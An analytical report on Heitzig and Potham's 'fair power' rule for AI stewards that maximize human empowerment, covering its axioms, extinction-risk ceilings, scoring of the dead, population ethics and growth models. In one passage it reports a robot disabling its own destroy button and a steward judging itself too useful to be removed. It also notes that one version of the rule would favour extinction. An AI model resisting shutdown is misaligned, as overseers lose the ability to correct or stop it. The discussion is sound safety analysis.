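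Because the model includes mistakes, having more options can lower a person's power. Suppose someone picks the right one of two options 99.3% of the time, and each further wrong option is as tempting as the first. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best number of options gives about 147, and the person's power falls if they get more. So in the standard example, doubling people's options has to mean doubling the number of goals they can really attain.

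### From one person to everybody

Present aggregate power, P, combines the individual scores of everyone alive at one moment:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The formula is easiest to follow when ξ is 1, because each person then adds a penalty of one divided by the number of goals they can attain. Someone with two attainable goals adds 1/2, and someone with a thousand adds 1/1,000. P rises as the total penalty falls. In the standard example, each person's penalty is about a billionth, the total is 7.45, and P is −2.9 bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret a negative P as net disempowerment, but only differences in P affect what the steward does.

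Three axioms shape the formula, and a plain sum violates all of them. Disempowerment Focus requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, but this would make a plain sum infinite. Inequality Aversion requires P to rise when some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as the first does not end up below the second. Moving bits between people leaves a plain sum unchanged. Limited Trade-Off requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. In a plain sum, a large enough gain can make up for any loss.

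The proof starts from an independence axiom. If someone has the same power in two situations, their score must not affect which situation is better. P therefore depends on a sum, with some curve applied to each person's bits before they are added. An axiom about delay then leaves only three kinds of curve: one that climbs ever more steeply, a straight line, and one that levels off. Inequality Aversion excludes the first two because neither favours the less powerful person. Limited Trade-Off also excludes them, because both rise without limit. Heitzig and Potham complete the proof with either axiom, although Disempowerment Focus would be enough, since it too requires the curve to level off.

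So anyone who accepts the axioms only has to choose ξ, which can be any positive number. Larger values give more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, giving one more bit to someone who has 20 lowers the total penalty 1,024 times as much as giving it to someone who has 30.

### How strongly the rule protects a person's last bit

Suppose several people have 1 bit each, which is a choice between two goals, and one of them loses that choice and drops to 0 bits. A corollary in the 2026 paper shows that no gain to k of the others can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the corollary covers gains to only one other person.

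Two people with 1 bit each have penalties of 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1. If the first person drops to 0 bits, their penalty alone is 1. The second person's penalty shrinks towards zero as their options multiply but never reaches it, so the total stays above 1 even if the second person has a billion goals.

Two other people could make up for it quite easily. Three people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 2 bits each, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1.5 again. Anything more than four goals each for the two winners would justify taking away the third person's only choice. (This calculation and the next two are original and use ξ = 1.)

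The protection also applies well above the last bit. If two people have 30 bits each and one drops to 29, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. The same is true whenever two people start out equal and one loses half their options.

A person's last bit matters more when weighed against gains to people who are already powerful. Someone with 30 bits has a penalty of only about a billionth, so it would take about 537 million such people, each gaining unlimited options, to offset one person's drop from 1 bit to 0.

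The total still allows small trades between people. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), calculates what makes up for one person losing an option when people have many. It is enough for someone with the same number to gain two options, or for someone with twice as many to gain five.

### Adding time and uncertainty

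Long-term power, L, applies the same method to moments and to possible futures:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}$$

Each moment u from the present t onwards has a penalty that depends on P at that moment. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later moments less weight. The symbol 𝔼 means the probability-weighted average over possible futures. A larger η gives more weight to the worst periods, and a larger ρ gives more weight to the worst futures.

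The axioms narrow the choice of formula less at this stage. Those for time allow formulas that favour an even spread of power over the years, formulas that favour peaks, and formulas that are neutral. The axioms for uncertainty allow a similar range. Heitzig and Potham chose positive values of η and ρ to discourage unequal periods and uncertain outcomes. They note that ρ = 1 is the only value that lets a computer work out L step by step. The 2025 version of the rule is equivalent to using ρ = 1, and it also sets ξ to 1.

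When ξ, η and ρ are all 1, the steward minimizes the expected total of everyone's penalties over time, which makes the case of extinction easy to test.

### The one-in-a-billion ceiling

The standard example needs a few more assumptions here. Everybody has the same power, the population is constant, and the dead continue to count, with 0 bits each. The project's effects are permanent, and refusing it involves no risk of extinction. All three parameters are 1. (The calculations in this part are original. Heitzig and Potham do not apply their rule to human extinction in this way.)

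If the steward refuses the project, each person's penalty stays at 2⁻³⁰. If the project succeeds, it falls to 2⁻³¹. If everyone dies, it rises to 1. With extinction probability p, the steward should go ahead when

$$(1 - p)\,2^{-31} + p < 2^{-30}$$

The break-even risk is 1/(2³¹ − 1), or about 1 in 2.1 billion. Population size cancels out, and so does the discount factor, because the gain and the loss both start immediately and last forever. Under the plain sum, the break-even risk was about 69 million times as large. Expected deaths at the break-even point fall from about 258 million to fewer than four.

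Making a project better barely raises the extinction risk this rule allows. Unlimited options for everybody would lower each person's penalty from a billionth to zero, and no project can do more than that. The highest risk the rule allows is therefore 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A steward that followed this rule would refuse to end all poverty, disease and ageing if doing so added a two-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

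This happens because the penalty runs from 1 for a person with no choice to 0 for a person with unlimited choice. A person's first bit covers half of that range, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Thirty bits cover all but the last billionth. This keeps other people's gains from outweighing the loss of a person's last remaining bit, since those who already have plenty can add almost nothing to the score. The same applies when the gain and the danger fall on the same people, because extinction takes everyone's most valuable bit while success can only add bits that are worth almost nothing.

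Even with no risk of extinction, the same steward would accept a medical treatment that gave everyone else unlimited options but was certain to kill seven people, and would refuse it if it killed eight. If the treatment only doubled everyone else's options, the limit would be three deaths. With all three parameters at 1, a one-in-a-billion risk to 8 billion people counts the same as eight certain deaths.

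Heitzig and Potham found similar caution in a small example with one person. A robot can give the person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a little to the person's power, because it gives them one more option. In a coma they could attain only one goal, staying alive, so their power would be 0 bits. If the person starts with 100 attainable goals and the robot discounts the future by 1% per step, it hands over the pill only if the chance of their taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million. Few people would object to that, since the pill offers so little benefit.

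A second example bears more directly on extinction. A robot opens a series of boxes and hands the switches inside to a person, to give them more control over the world. Some switches would destroy the world, and the robot sometimes flips one by mistake because its choices are partly random. If the share of such switches grows from box to box, the expected loss from opening the next box eventually equals the gain, and the robot should stop. Heitzig and Potham don't say how early that point would come. In the standard example, it comes when the next box carries a risk of one in two billion.

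### How the ceiling depends on the parameters

In general, if people have b₀ bits now and would have b₁ if the project succeeded, the break-even risk depends on the product of the three parameters:

$$p^* = \frac{2^{-\kappa b_0} - 2^{-\kappa b_1}}{1 - 2^{-\kappa b_1}}, \qquad \kappa = \xi\eta\rho$$

The ceiling is 2 to the power of −κb₀. The table gives both figures for people with 30 bits each.

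| κ (ξ × η × ρ) | Break-even risk for doubling everyone's options | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

As κ approaches zero, the break-even risk approaches the plain sum's 3.2% and the ceiling disappears. A κ of about 0.1 looks fairly sensible, and the axioms permit it. It also need not weaken the protection between people. With ξ = 1, η = 1 and ρ = 0.1, one person's last bit is as safe from one other person's gains as before, and the steward would accept almost a 1% risk of extinction for the standard project.

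But no fixed value of κ stays sensible as people gain power. With κ = 1, the ceiling is about one in a thousand for people with 10 bits, one in a million at 20 bits and one in a trillion at 40. Each project that doubles everyone's options halves the risk that the steward will accept for the next one. Setting κ to 0.1 only slows this decline, and the ceiling still falls to one in a billion at 300 bits. It makes some sense to become more careful when you have more to lose, but a plain sum also has that effect, and much more gently.

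The ceiling depends far more heavily than the plain sum's break-even risk on how finely the steward divides up the world. If the steward distinguished a thousand times as many goals, the ceiling would fall from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance when some goals come in many more variants than others. They suggest treating each possible state of the world model as one goal. That removes one arbitrary choice, but the number of states still depends on how detailed the model is.

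### Fairness between people is not enough

It is tempting to blame the low ceiling on fairness, but fairness between people does not produce it alone. Suppose the steward used the same formula for P and then took the ordinary expected value over uncertain outcomes. The axioms for uncertainty allow this. When everyone has equal power, the logarithm in P turns the penalties back into bits, so success adds one bit to P and extinction removes 30. The break-even risk is 1/31 again, and there is no ceiling. (This is an original calculation with ξ = 1.)

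The ceiling appears because a positive ρ makes the steward average the penalties over possible futures before taking any logarithm. A future in which everyone has 0 bits then dominates the average, just as a person with 0 bits dominates a population. Heitzig and Potham say they chose a positive ρ because they want the AI system to reduce uncertainty. That aim is reasonable, but it is separate from protecting the weak, and it doesn't require a ρ as high as 1.

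The assumption that everyone is equally powerful is just as important. Suppose that one person in a thousand, or 8 million people in all, has only 1 bit, and everybody else has 30. The average penalty is then about 0.0005, almost all of it from those 8 million. These original calculations keep the other assumptions and set all three parameters to 1:

| Project | Break-even risk, plain sum | Break-even risk, fair power rule |
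|---|---|---|
| Doubles everyone's options | 3.2% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Doubles options only for people with 30 bits | 3.2% | 1 in 2.1 billion |
| Raises people with 1 bit to 30 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

So the fair power rule can also lead a steward to accept substantial risks. To give 8 million people the same options as everyone else, the steward would accept a risk amounting to about 4 million expected deaths. Under the plain sum, the steward would accept only twice that risk. The two rules differ very little over this project, although they differ enormously over projects that help people who are already well off.

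Many real people are in prison, seriously ill or very young, so this unequal world is probably more realistic than the equal one. The one-in-a-billion ceiling applies to a world where nobody is badly off. A steward could therefore take large risks while some people have almost no power, then become too cautious to act once it had helped them.

### The score of the dead

The ceiling would be zero if a dead person's score could fall below 0 bits without limit. Heitzig and Potham prevent this with an assumption called Coverage, which requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals. Some goal then always has a C of 1, even if the person did nothing to attain it, so nobody's power falls below 0 bits.

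In a later paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, drop Coverage to measure only the goals a person has yet to attain. If none of these is attainable, the person's power is minus infinity. That is harmless in their work because they consider one person and do not add up penalties. In the fair power rule, it would make each dead person's penalty infinite, so the steward would have to refuse every project that carried any risk of extinction, or even of a single death.

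Whether the ceiling is tiny or absent thus depends on a technical assumption about which goals to count. The calculation also assumes that people stay in the sum after they die, and the result can change completely if they drop out.

### Minimal individual rights

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in the strength of their inequality aversion. In defence, they appeal to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that no gain to other people can justify taking away. They cite Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996). *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* models a system of rights as a game form, which specifies what each person can do and what results from everyone's choices together, but not what anyone wants. In this framework, people can have preferences about how society makes a decision as well as about the outcome.

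This supports giving each person some protected choices. It is less clear that the fair power rule gives them any. With ξ = 1, two people who gain enough can buy a third person's last choice, which is not how rights usually work. To protect one person with 1 bit against 8 billion others with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 33. With η and ρ still at 1, that would put the risk ceiling for people with 30 bits at about 10⁻²⁹⁸, and no action of any kind could meet such a standard. (Both figures are original calculations.)

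The argument from rights also fits extinction risk poorly. It concerns cases in which one person loses so that another can gain, whereas in the standard example of extinction risk, everybody faces the same danger and stands to gain the same benefit. Suppose all 8 billion people would gladly accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying in return for twice as many options. The steward would still refuse on their behalf, because the risk is about 2,000 times too high. The objection that future generations have not agreed to the risk concerns who should have a say, and it doesn't support this particular exchange rate between danger and options.

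People might also find it hard to get rid of a steward that refused too much. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use it or depend too much on the robot's help. But it disables the destroy button, because losing the robot's help would permanently leave people with less power. A steward that judged itself useful could disable its destroy button for the same reason.

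### What the experiment tested

The 2025 paper reports one experiment with the rule. Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated human in a small grid, with a locked door between the human and the square the human wanted to reach. Only the robot could fetch the key and open the door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted and treated every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the human would act for each possible goal. In the second, it used that model to reward the robot for the human's power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times from different random starting points. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so that the human could get through.

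The experiment shows that the score can guide a robot through several steps towards a helpful result without rewarding the steps themselves. It does not test the rule's distinctive features. There is only one human, so ξ cannot make the robot fairer. Nobody can die, and no action trades a large benefit against a small chance of permanent loss. Almost any measure that rewards access to more squares would favour opening the door. Yang and colleagues used two-person grids, which would test fairness better, but they tried only a plain sum of the two people's empowerment.

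Heitzig and Potham do not claim that the experiment settles much. They want tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people and, above all, thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail. They warn that a flawed training process could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate world model, leading the AI system into wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they mention that a system maximizing such a measure can manipulate which goals are counted.

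Errors in the world model matter even more when the ceiling is one in a billion. Nobody knows how to estimate the extinction risk of a new technology that precisely. If a steward allowed for a one-in-a-million chance that its model had missed a fatal danger, that chance alone would be a thousand times the ceiling, and it would refuse the project. If the model wrongly put the risk at exactly zero, the steward would go ahead however strict the rule was.

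## Does extinction always get the lowest score?

The one-in-a-billion ceiling depends on keeping 8 billion dead people in the sum with 0 bits each. If the sum excluded the dead, the same formula would give extinction the best possible score. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine which is right, because it measures the influence of somebody who acts, and the dead don't act. Whoever writes the aggregation rule has to decide whether to count the dead and, if so, what score to give them.

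### Four scores for an empty world

The table gives the score at a single moment for the standard population, for a disaster that kills half of it, and for extinction. Survivors keep 30 bits each. (These are original calculations, with all three parameters of the fair power rule set to 1 here and below.)

| Rule | 8 billion alive | Half of them die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the living | 240 billion bits | 120 billion bits | 0 |
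| Average over the living | 30 bits | 30 bits | Undefined |
| Fair power rule, dead stay on the list at 0 bits | −2.9 bits | −31.9 bits | −32.9 bits |
| Fair power rule, living only | −2.9 bits | −1.9 bits | Plus infinity |

A plain sum is the same whether or not the dead stay on the list, because each of them would add 0 bits.

An average over the living is undefined at extinction, because it would be zero bits divided by zero people, so the steward has to choose a value separately. If it chooses 0, the break-even risk for the standard project is 1/31, as with the sum. Nothing in the idea of an average rules out choosing 29 instead, which would make the break-even risk 50%.

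The average also gives the wrong result in cases far short of extinction. In the unequal world, where 8 million people have 1 bit and everybody else has 30, the average is 29.97 bits. If those 8 million people die, it rises to 30, although nobody has gained anything.

The fair power rule gives extinction the lowest score in its row as long as the dead stay on the list. Each dead person adds a penalty of 1, so extinction brings the total penalty to 8 billion and the score to about −32.9. If the dead are left out, the score rises whenever anybody dies, because every living person adds some penalty, however small. Halving a population of equally powerful people halves the total penalty, which raises the score by one bit. A single survivor with 30 bits would bring the score to +30. When nobody is left, the total penalty is zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is plus infinity. A steward using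 this version would have a reason to cause extinction, not just to tolerate some risk of it.

It would also have a reason to kill the people the rule was meant to protect. In the unequal world, giving the 8 million weakest people 30 bits each would raise the score by 19 bits, and killing them would raise it very slightly more.

As written, Heitzig and Potham's formulas avoid this because they sum over a fixed set of people. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics problems like those in welfare theory to arise in "very large contexts", but they can arise with just two people. If a robot looks after a couple with equal power, and one of them dies and is removed from the set, the score rises by a bit.

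### The same fault in poverty statistics

Economists have found this problem in official statistics. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) pointed out that when a poor person dies of poverty, all the commonly used measures show less poverty, which they called a "glaring paradox".

The usual fix is to keep the dead person on the list. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) followed Kanbur and Mukherjee in extending the income records of people who died prematurely with a fictitious income. When they applied this to old-age poverty in 11 European economies, the effect depended on the income they assigned. That income plays the same role as the 0 bits in the fair power rule, and both values are choices.

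*Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) presents measures of deprivation that combine poverty with premature death. It finds that leaving out premature deaths understates the world's total deprivation in 2015 by at least 36%.

### How long should the dead stay on the list?

These economists add back only people who died too early. A steward that kept everyone on the list forever would run into ordinary mortality. Suppose people live for 80 years, so that 100 million die each year and as many are born. Each death adds a permanent penalty of 1. After 80 years there are 8 billion dead on the list, and the score is as low as it would have been if everybody had died at the start. After that it is lower, because humanity keeps producing people who will one day be dead. Over any period longer than about 160 years, the steward would find a smaller total penalty in immediate extinction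 than in survival. (This original calculation leaves out people who are already dead and gives every year equal weight. A discount of more than about 1.25% a year would reverse the result.)

The one-in-a-billion ceiling therefore needs a list of places rather than individuals. The list has 8 billion places, each of which passes from one person to the next, and an empty place scores 0 bits. This works, but somebody has to choose the number of places. With 10 billion places and 8 billion people, the 2 billion empty places would make up almost the whole penalty. Filling them with people who had one bit each would reduce the penalty by a billion, while doubling the options of everybody now alive would reduce it by less than four, so the steward would prioritize births over nearly everything else.

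Another possibility is to copy the economists and keep each dead person on the list only for the years they would otherwise have lived. Ordinary deaths then add no penalty. After extinction, though, the list empties within a lifetime and the penalties stop. If people have 40 years left on average, extinction adds a total penalty of about 40 per person, while survival at 30 bits each adds about a billionth per person each year. Survival would take 43 billion years to add up to a larger penalty, so the steward would still protect humanity. At 10 bits each, it would take only 41,000 years.

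On this list a longer future makes the steward bolder. The break-even risk for the standard project is about 1 in 86,000 if humanity would otherwise last a million years, and 1.2% if it would last a billion. The gain from success grows with every generation that enjoys it, whereas the loss from extinction covers only the people who die in it. (The figures for this list are original and assume a constant population and no discounting.)

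Extinction's score also depends on how the programmer represents it. Heitzig and Potham assume a world with a finite number of states and add no penalties after a final state. If extinction counts as final, the 8 billion dead add their penalties for one step of the calculation instead of forever. With negligible discounting, 8 billion living people with 30 bits each would accumulate the same penalty in about a billion steps. That is a billion years if each step is a year, or 34 years if each step is a second. To score extinction as the catastrophe it is, the programmer has to let the empty world continue and keep adding penalties for it.

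Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative, which they say is more popular in welfare philosophy, that combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining people. This gives each person one entry, but that entry still depends on how death is treated. If the penalties stop when the person dies, someone who has 30 bits for 40 years scores one bit more than someone who has 30 bits for 80. (This is again an original calculation without discounting.) The years after an early death would have to count at 0 bits, or at some other figure, for a long life to score better than a short one.

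### Powerless people don't always score zero

Under Klyubin's measure, a powerless person always has 0 bits, so it seems natural to give the dead 0 bits too. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, whether a powerless person has 0 bits depends on the version.

In their 2025 version, a person's power can be negative. Suppose there are k possible goals, and each possible outcome satisfies exactly one. If the same outcome will happen whatever the person does, they score 0 bits. If the outcome is pure chance, they score −log₂ k when ζ = 2. A person who could choose freely among the same outcomes would score +log₂ k, and Heitzig and Potham like this symmetry. With 1,024 outcomes, the two scores are −10 and +10 bits.

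Even in a plain sum, extinction doesn't always get the lowest score. If eight billion people had −10 bits each, their total would be −80 billion bits, which is lower than the zero for extinction. Under the fair power rule, one person with −10 bits would add as much penalty as 1,024 dead people with 0 bits each. The Coverage assumption in the 2026 paper rules out negative scores like these.

Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a choice of goals by treating every state of the world as a goal, but this can make scores too high instead. A person's score is then the base-2 logarithm of a sum that counts 1 for the present state and a discounted amount for each state that might follow. Imagine someone who can't affect anything and watches one very long, fixed future. Each later state counts as a goal that comes true, with a weight that is multiplied by γ² at each step if ζ = 2. With γ = 0.99, the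 weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so this spectator scores about 5.7 bits, the same as a person with a free and immediate choice among 50 things.

The calculation depends only on which states the world reaches, not on whether the person is alive to see them. A dead person on the list would therefore also score 5.7 bits if the world's later course were fixed. If the world took one of two equally likely turns at every step, the dead person would score about 1 bit. With the dead at 5.7 bits and the living still at 30, the break-even risk for the standard project rises from 1 in 2.1 billion to about 1 in 43 million. (These figures are this report's own calculations from Heitzig and Potham's formula.) Extinction therefore counts as less bad in a predictable universe. This is an unwanted side effect of a reasonable attempt to solve a different problem.

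### What population ethics adds

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main proposals. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding, so an extra person improves the world only if their well-being is above that amount. Presentism counts only people who are alive now.

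Bits can take the place of well-being in all of these. The table compares the 8 billion people of the standard example with a much larger population that has very little choice. (The figures are original. The critical level is 5 bits, and the row for people alive now assumes that today's 8 billion have 30 bits in one outcome and 1 bit in the other.)

| Rule | 8 billion people, 30 bits each | 250 billion people, 1 bit each | Nobody |
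|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 billion | 250 billion | 0 |
| Average over the living | 30 | 1 | Undefined |
| Critical level of 5 bits | 200 billion | −1,000 billion | 0 |
| People alive now | 240 billion | 8 billion | 0 |
| Fair power rule, living only | −2.9 | −36.9 | Plus infinity |

The total view ranks the larger population first, even though each of its members has only one choice between two things. This resembles Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that for any population, however well off, some larger one would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

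Measuring in bits makes the conclusion much easier to reach. Thirty-one people with two options each together have more bits than one person with a billion options. If the steward added up options instead, it would take more than 500 million such people to outweigh that one person. The steward would also accept a 4% chance of extinction to replace the standard population with 250 billion people who have 1 bit each, and a 76% chance to replace it with a trillion such people.

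Some philosophers defend the repugnant conclusion by arguing that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who lives it, and that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, sets out these arguments. They don't apply well to empowerment, because its zero point has a different meaning. Zero well-being usually stands for a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than one without any experiences, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga explain in *The structure of critical sets*. Zero bits of empowerment means only that a person can't affect anything. A newborn baby may have close to 0 bits and be perfectly happy, while a miserable person may have 30, so a score of 1 bit doesn't show that a life is worth living.

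A critical level blocks the conclusion in its original form, but Greaves explains two problems with it. Enough people just above the level can still outscore any smaller population. With a level of 5 bits, slightly more than 2 trillion people with 5.1 bits each, or about 34 options, would outscore the standard population. A critical level can also rank adding a few very badly off people above adding many moderately well-off ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Adding one person with 0 bits lowers the score by 5, while adding six people with 4 bits each lowers it by 6. Raising the level makes the first problem less troubling but the second one worse.

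The level also changes how much extinction risk the steward will accept, because it is subtracted for each person and an empty world has no people. The break-even risk for the standard project is 3.8% at a level of 5 bits, close to the plain sum's 3.2%, and 50% at 29 bits. Above 30 bits, the present population has a negative score, so extinction would raise the score.

The version of the fair power rule that leaves out the dead has, in effect, an infinite critical level, because under its Disempowerment Focus axiom any newcomer who isn't all-powerful lowers the score. *Population Ethics* raises a similar objection to the view that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones isn't good, which in a simple version ranks an empty world above one where almost everybody flourishes and a few people have a terrible disease. The fair power rule without the dead would lead a steward to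 choose the empty world even if nobody had the disease.

The average view is less strange when it covers everyone who ever lives, as philosophers intend, instead of only the living. People who have already lived then keep the average defined after extinction. Imagine that 100 billion people in the past had 20 bits each, and that today's 8 billion have 30. If humanity ends now, the average over all of history is 20.7 bits. If another trillion people live with 31 bits each, it is 30. If they live with 15 bits each it falls to 15.6, and the steward would rather have had extinction. (The numbers are illustrative.)

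Whether extinction is bad on this view depends on whether later people would do better than the average so far. According to *Population Ethics*, they probably would, because progress has been raising human welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when there are enough people our choices can't affect, many views of this type lead to the same decisions as some additive view. In the example, a small extra population would raise the average only if its members had more than 20.7 bits, so that number would work much like a critical level.

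Greaves objects that presentism treats two futures as equally good even if the people in one are blissful and the people in the other are in agony, as long as none of them has been born yet. A presentist steward wouldn't care whether people two centuries from now had 30 bits, had no bits or never existed.

A better choice of theory won't remove all of these problems. Several philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists, even though most people find those conditions compelling. Greaves notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way to avoid all of these conflicts. For empowerment, that would mean accepting the 250 billion people with one choice each.

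### Collapses that nobody recovers from

A disaster that spares some people leaves total empowerment above zero, but how much it matters in the long run depends on whether the population grows back. Parfit compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and claims that the last 1% of deaths matter most. That claim relies on the survivors' numbers recovering. If the population stayed at 1% of its old size forever, the first war would destroy 99% of all future empowerment, and killing the survivors too would destroy only the remaining 1%, however long the future was.

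Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether economic models of fertility predict such a recovery. They accept for the sake of argument that what matters is the number of good lives over all time. To compare disasters, they use the long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost immediately. For extinction, the ratio is 1. They assume that governments already divide their spending among dangers so that the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good for people alive now. Under that assumption, somebody who cares about all generations should put extra money where the ratio is highest. If populations recover, every smaller disaster has a ratio below 1, so preventing extinction comes first.

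Only one of their three models predicts recovery after a disaster that kills people and leaves everything else intact. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they can raise more children until the population reaches its old limit. If family size depends on social norms instead, the survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster. A population that loses half its members then stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

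In the third model, by the economists Barro and Becker, a disaster has two opposing effects on fertility. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but labour is scarce and wages are high, so time spent on children costs more. With standard parameter values, populations partly recover from losses below about 13%. Larger losses grow over time, so the ratio for preventing them is above 1, and it peaks for disasters that kill about 35% of the population. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that such cases could exist.

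They are more confident about disasters that destroy people and wealth together. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, tools and buildings, each survivor has as much to work with as before. Wages and family sizes don't change, so the population stays half as large as it would have been. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie adds that none of the three models predicts recovery if natural resources are lost in the same proportion.

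For a steward that adds up bits, a 2% risk of such a war would be as bad as a 1% risk of extinction. A war that spared the factories would be hardly any better if the population still failed to recover. Each survivor would have twice the equipment, but even if that doubled their options, 4 billion people with 31 bits each would have 124 billion bits, compared with 120 billion at 30 bits each. (These are original calculations.) The fair power rule without the dead would instead count a permanent halving of the population as a lasting gain.

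Alexandrie and Eden illustrate how much depends on whether a population increase is permanent. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and they add $40,000 of investment so that wealth per person stays the same. If the population remains larger forever, and about 10²⁴ people are still to come, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion future lives. That is about 1,000 times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking the figure literally, and one model of family decisions seems unlikely to hold for 10²⁴ people.

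The Malthusian model fits modern societies poorly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden allow that it might apply again in the distant future, if evolution favours people who want large families or if machine labour grows until it runs short of energy or land. Populations would then recover, and Parfit's comparison would hold again. A steward therefore needs to forecast human fertility to judge how much worse extinction is than a very large war.

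### Who counts as human?

The list also needs a rule about successors. Alexandrie and Eden mention uploading, which means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer, among the technologies that could overturn their population models. Heitzig and Potham expect a system working on a very large scale to have trouble identifying who counts as human, and they offer no test.

If uploads don't count, a world in which everyone has chosen to become one scores the same as extinction, so the steward would try to prevent it. If they do count, copying them is an easy way to raise the total. Eight trillion uploads with 1 bit each would have 8 trillion bits, and a steward using the plain sum would accept a 97% risk of extinction to reach that total. Treating humanity as one agent would remove part of this incentive, because copies would add to what humanity could bring about together only if they made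 different choices.

Gradual change is harder to handle. If people altered their bodies and minds a little in each generation, there would be no obvious point at which to stop counting them as human. A steward with a strict definition of "human" would eventually record humanity as extinct, even though nobody had died early.

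## What do economic models of growth and extinction risk find?

Economists have studied almost the same choice, with people's consumption in place of their options. In their models, a new technology would make everyone richer but might kill everyone, and a planner decides how much risk to take. Like the steward, the planner needs a score for the dead. Economists at least have some evidence for this score, because the extra pay people demand for dangerous work indicates how much they value their lives.

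### Why extra consumption can run out of value

The models convert consumption into a score called utility. Most use a formula with constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person feels the same about gambling a given share of their consumption whether they are rich or poor:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here c is consumption, and the coefficient γ sets how cautious the person is. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent between keeping their consumption as it is and tossing a coin to double or halve it. When γ is 2, they would give up as much as 20% of their consumption to avoid the toss.

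With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, just as every doubling of options adds one bit. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much. Whenever the coefficient is above 1, these shrinking gains have a finite sum, so utility has a ceiling no matter how much consumption grows.

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, since the dead get a utility of zero. Without ū, a coefficient above 1 would make everybody's utility negative, and extinction would be an improvement. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) leaves ū out when it models households that might veto AI because they can't buy shares in it. Scoring extinction at zero makes AI look better to these households, which works against the paper's result. Leaving out ū would be disastrous in a planner's objective, as leaving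 the dead out of the fair power rule would be.

### How long to gamble on growth

The economist Charles Jones applied this formula to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

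The answer depends on the gap between living and extinction, which Jones takes from the value that Americans put on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and Jones sets ū to match. With logarithmic utility, losing your life is then as bad as 8.7 doublings of your consumption would be good. (The figure of 8.7 is an original calculation.)

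The planner should keep the AI running while the yearly growth it produces exceeds the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At the start, growth is 10% and the risk multiplied by this value is 6%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

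With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the value of life rises much faster, so the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%.

The one-in-three gamble depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk from the AI. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner weighs 10% growth against a 12% loss and never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

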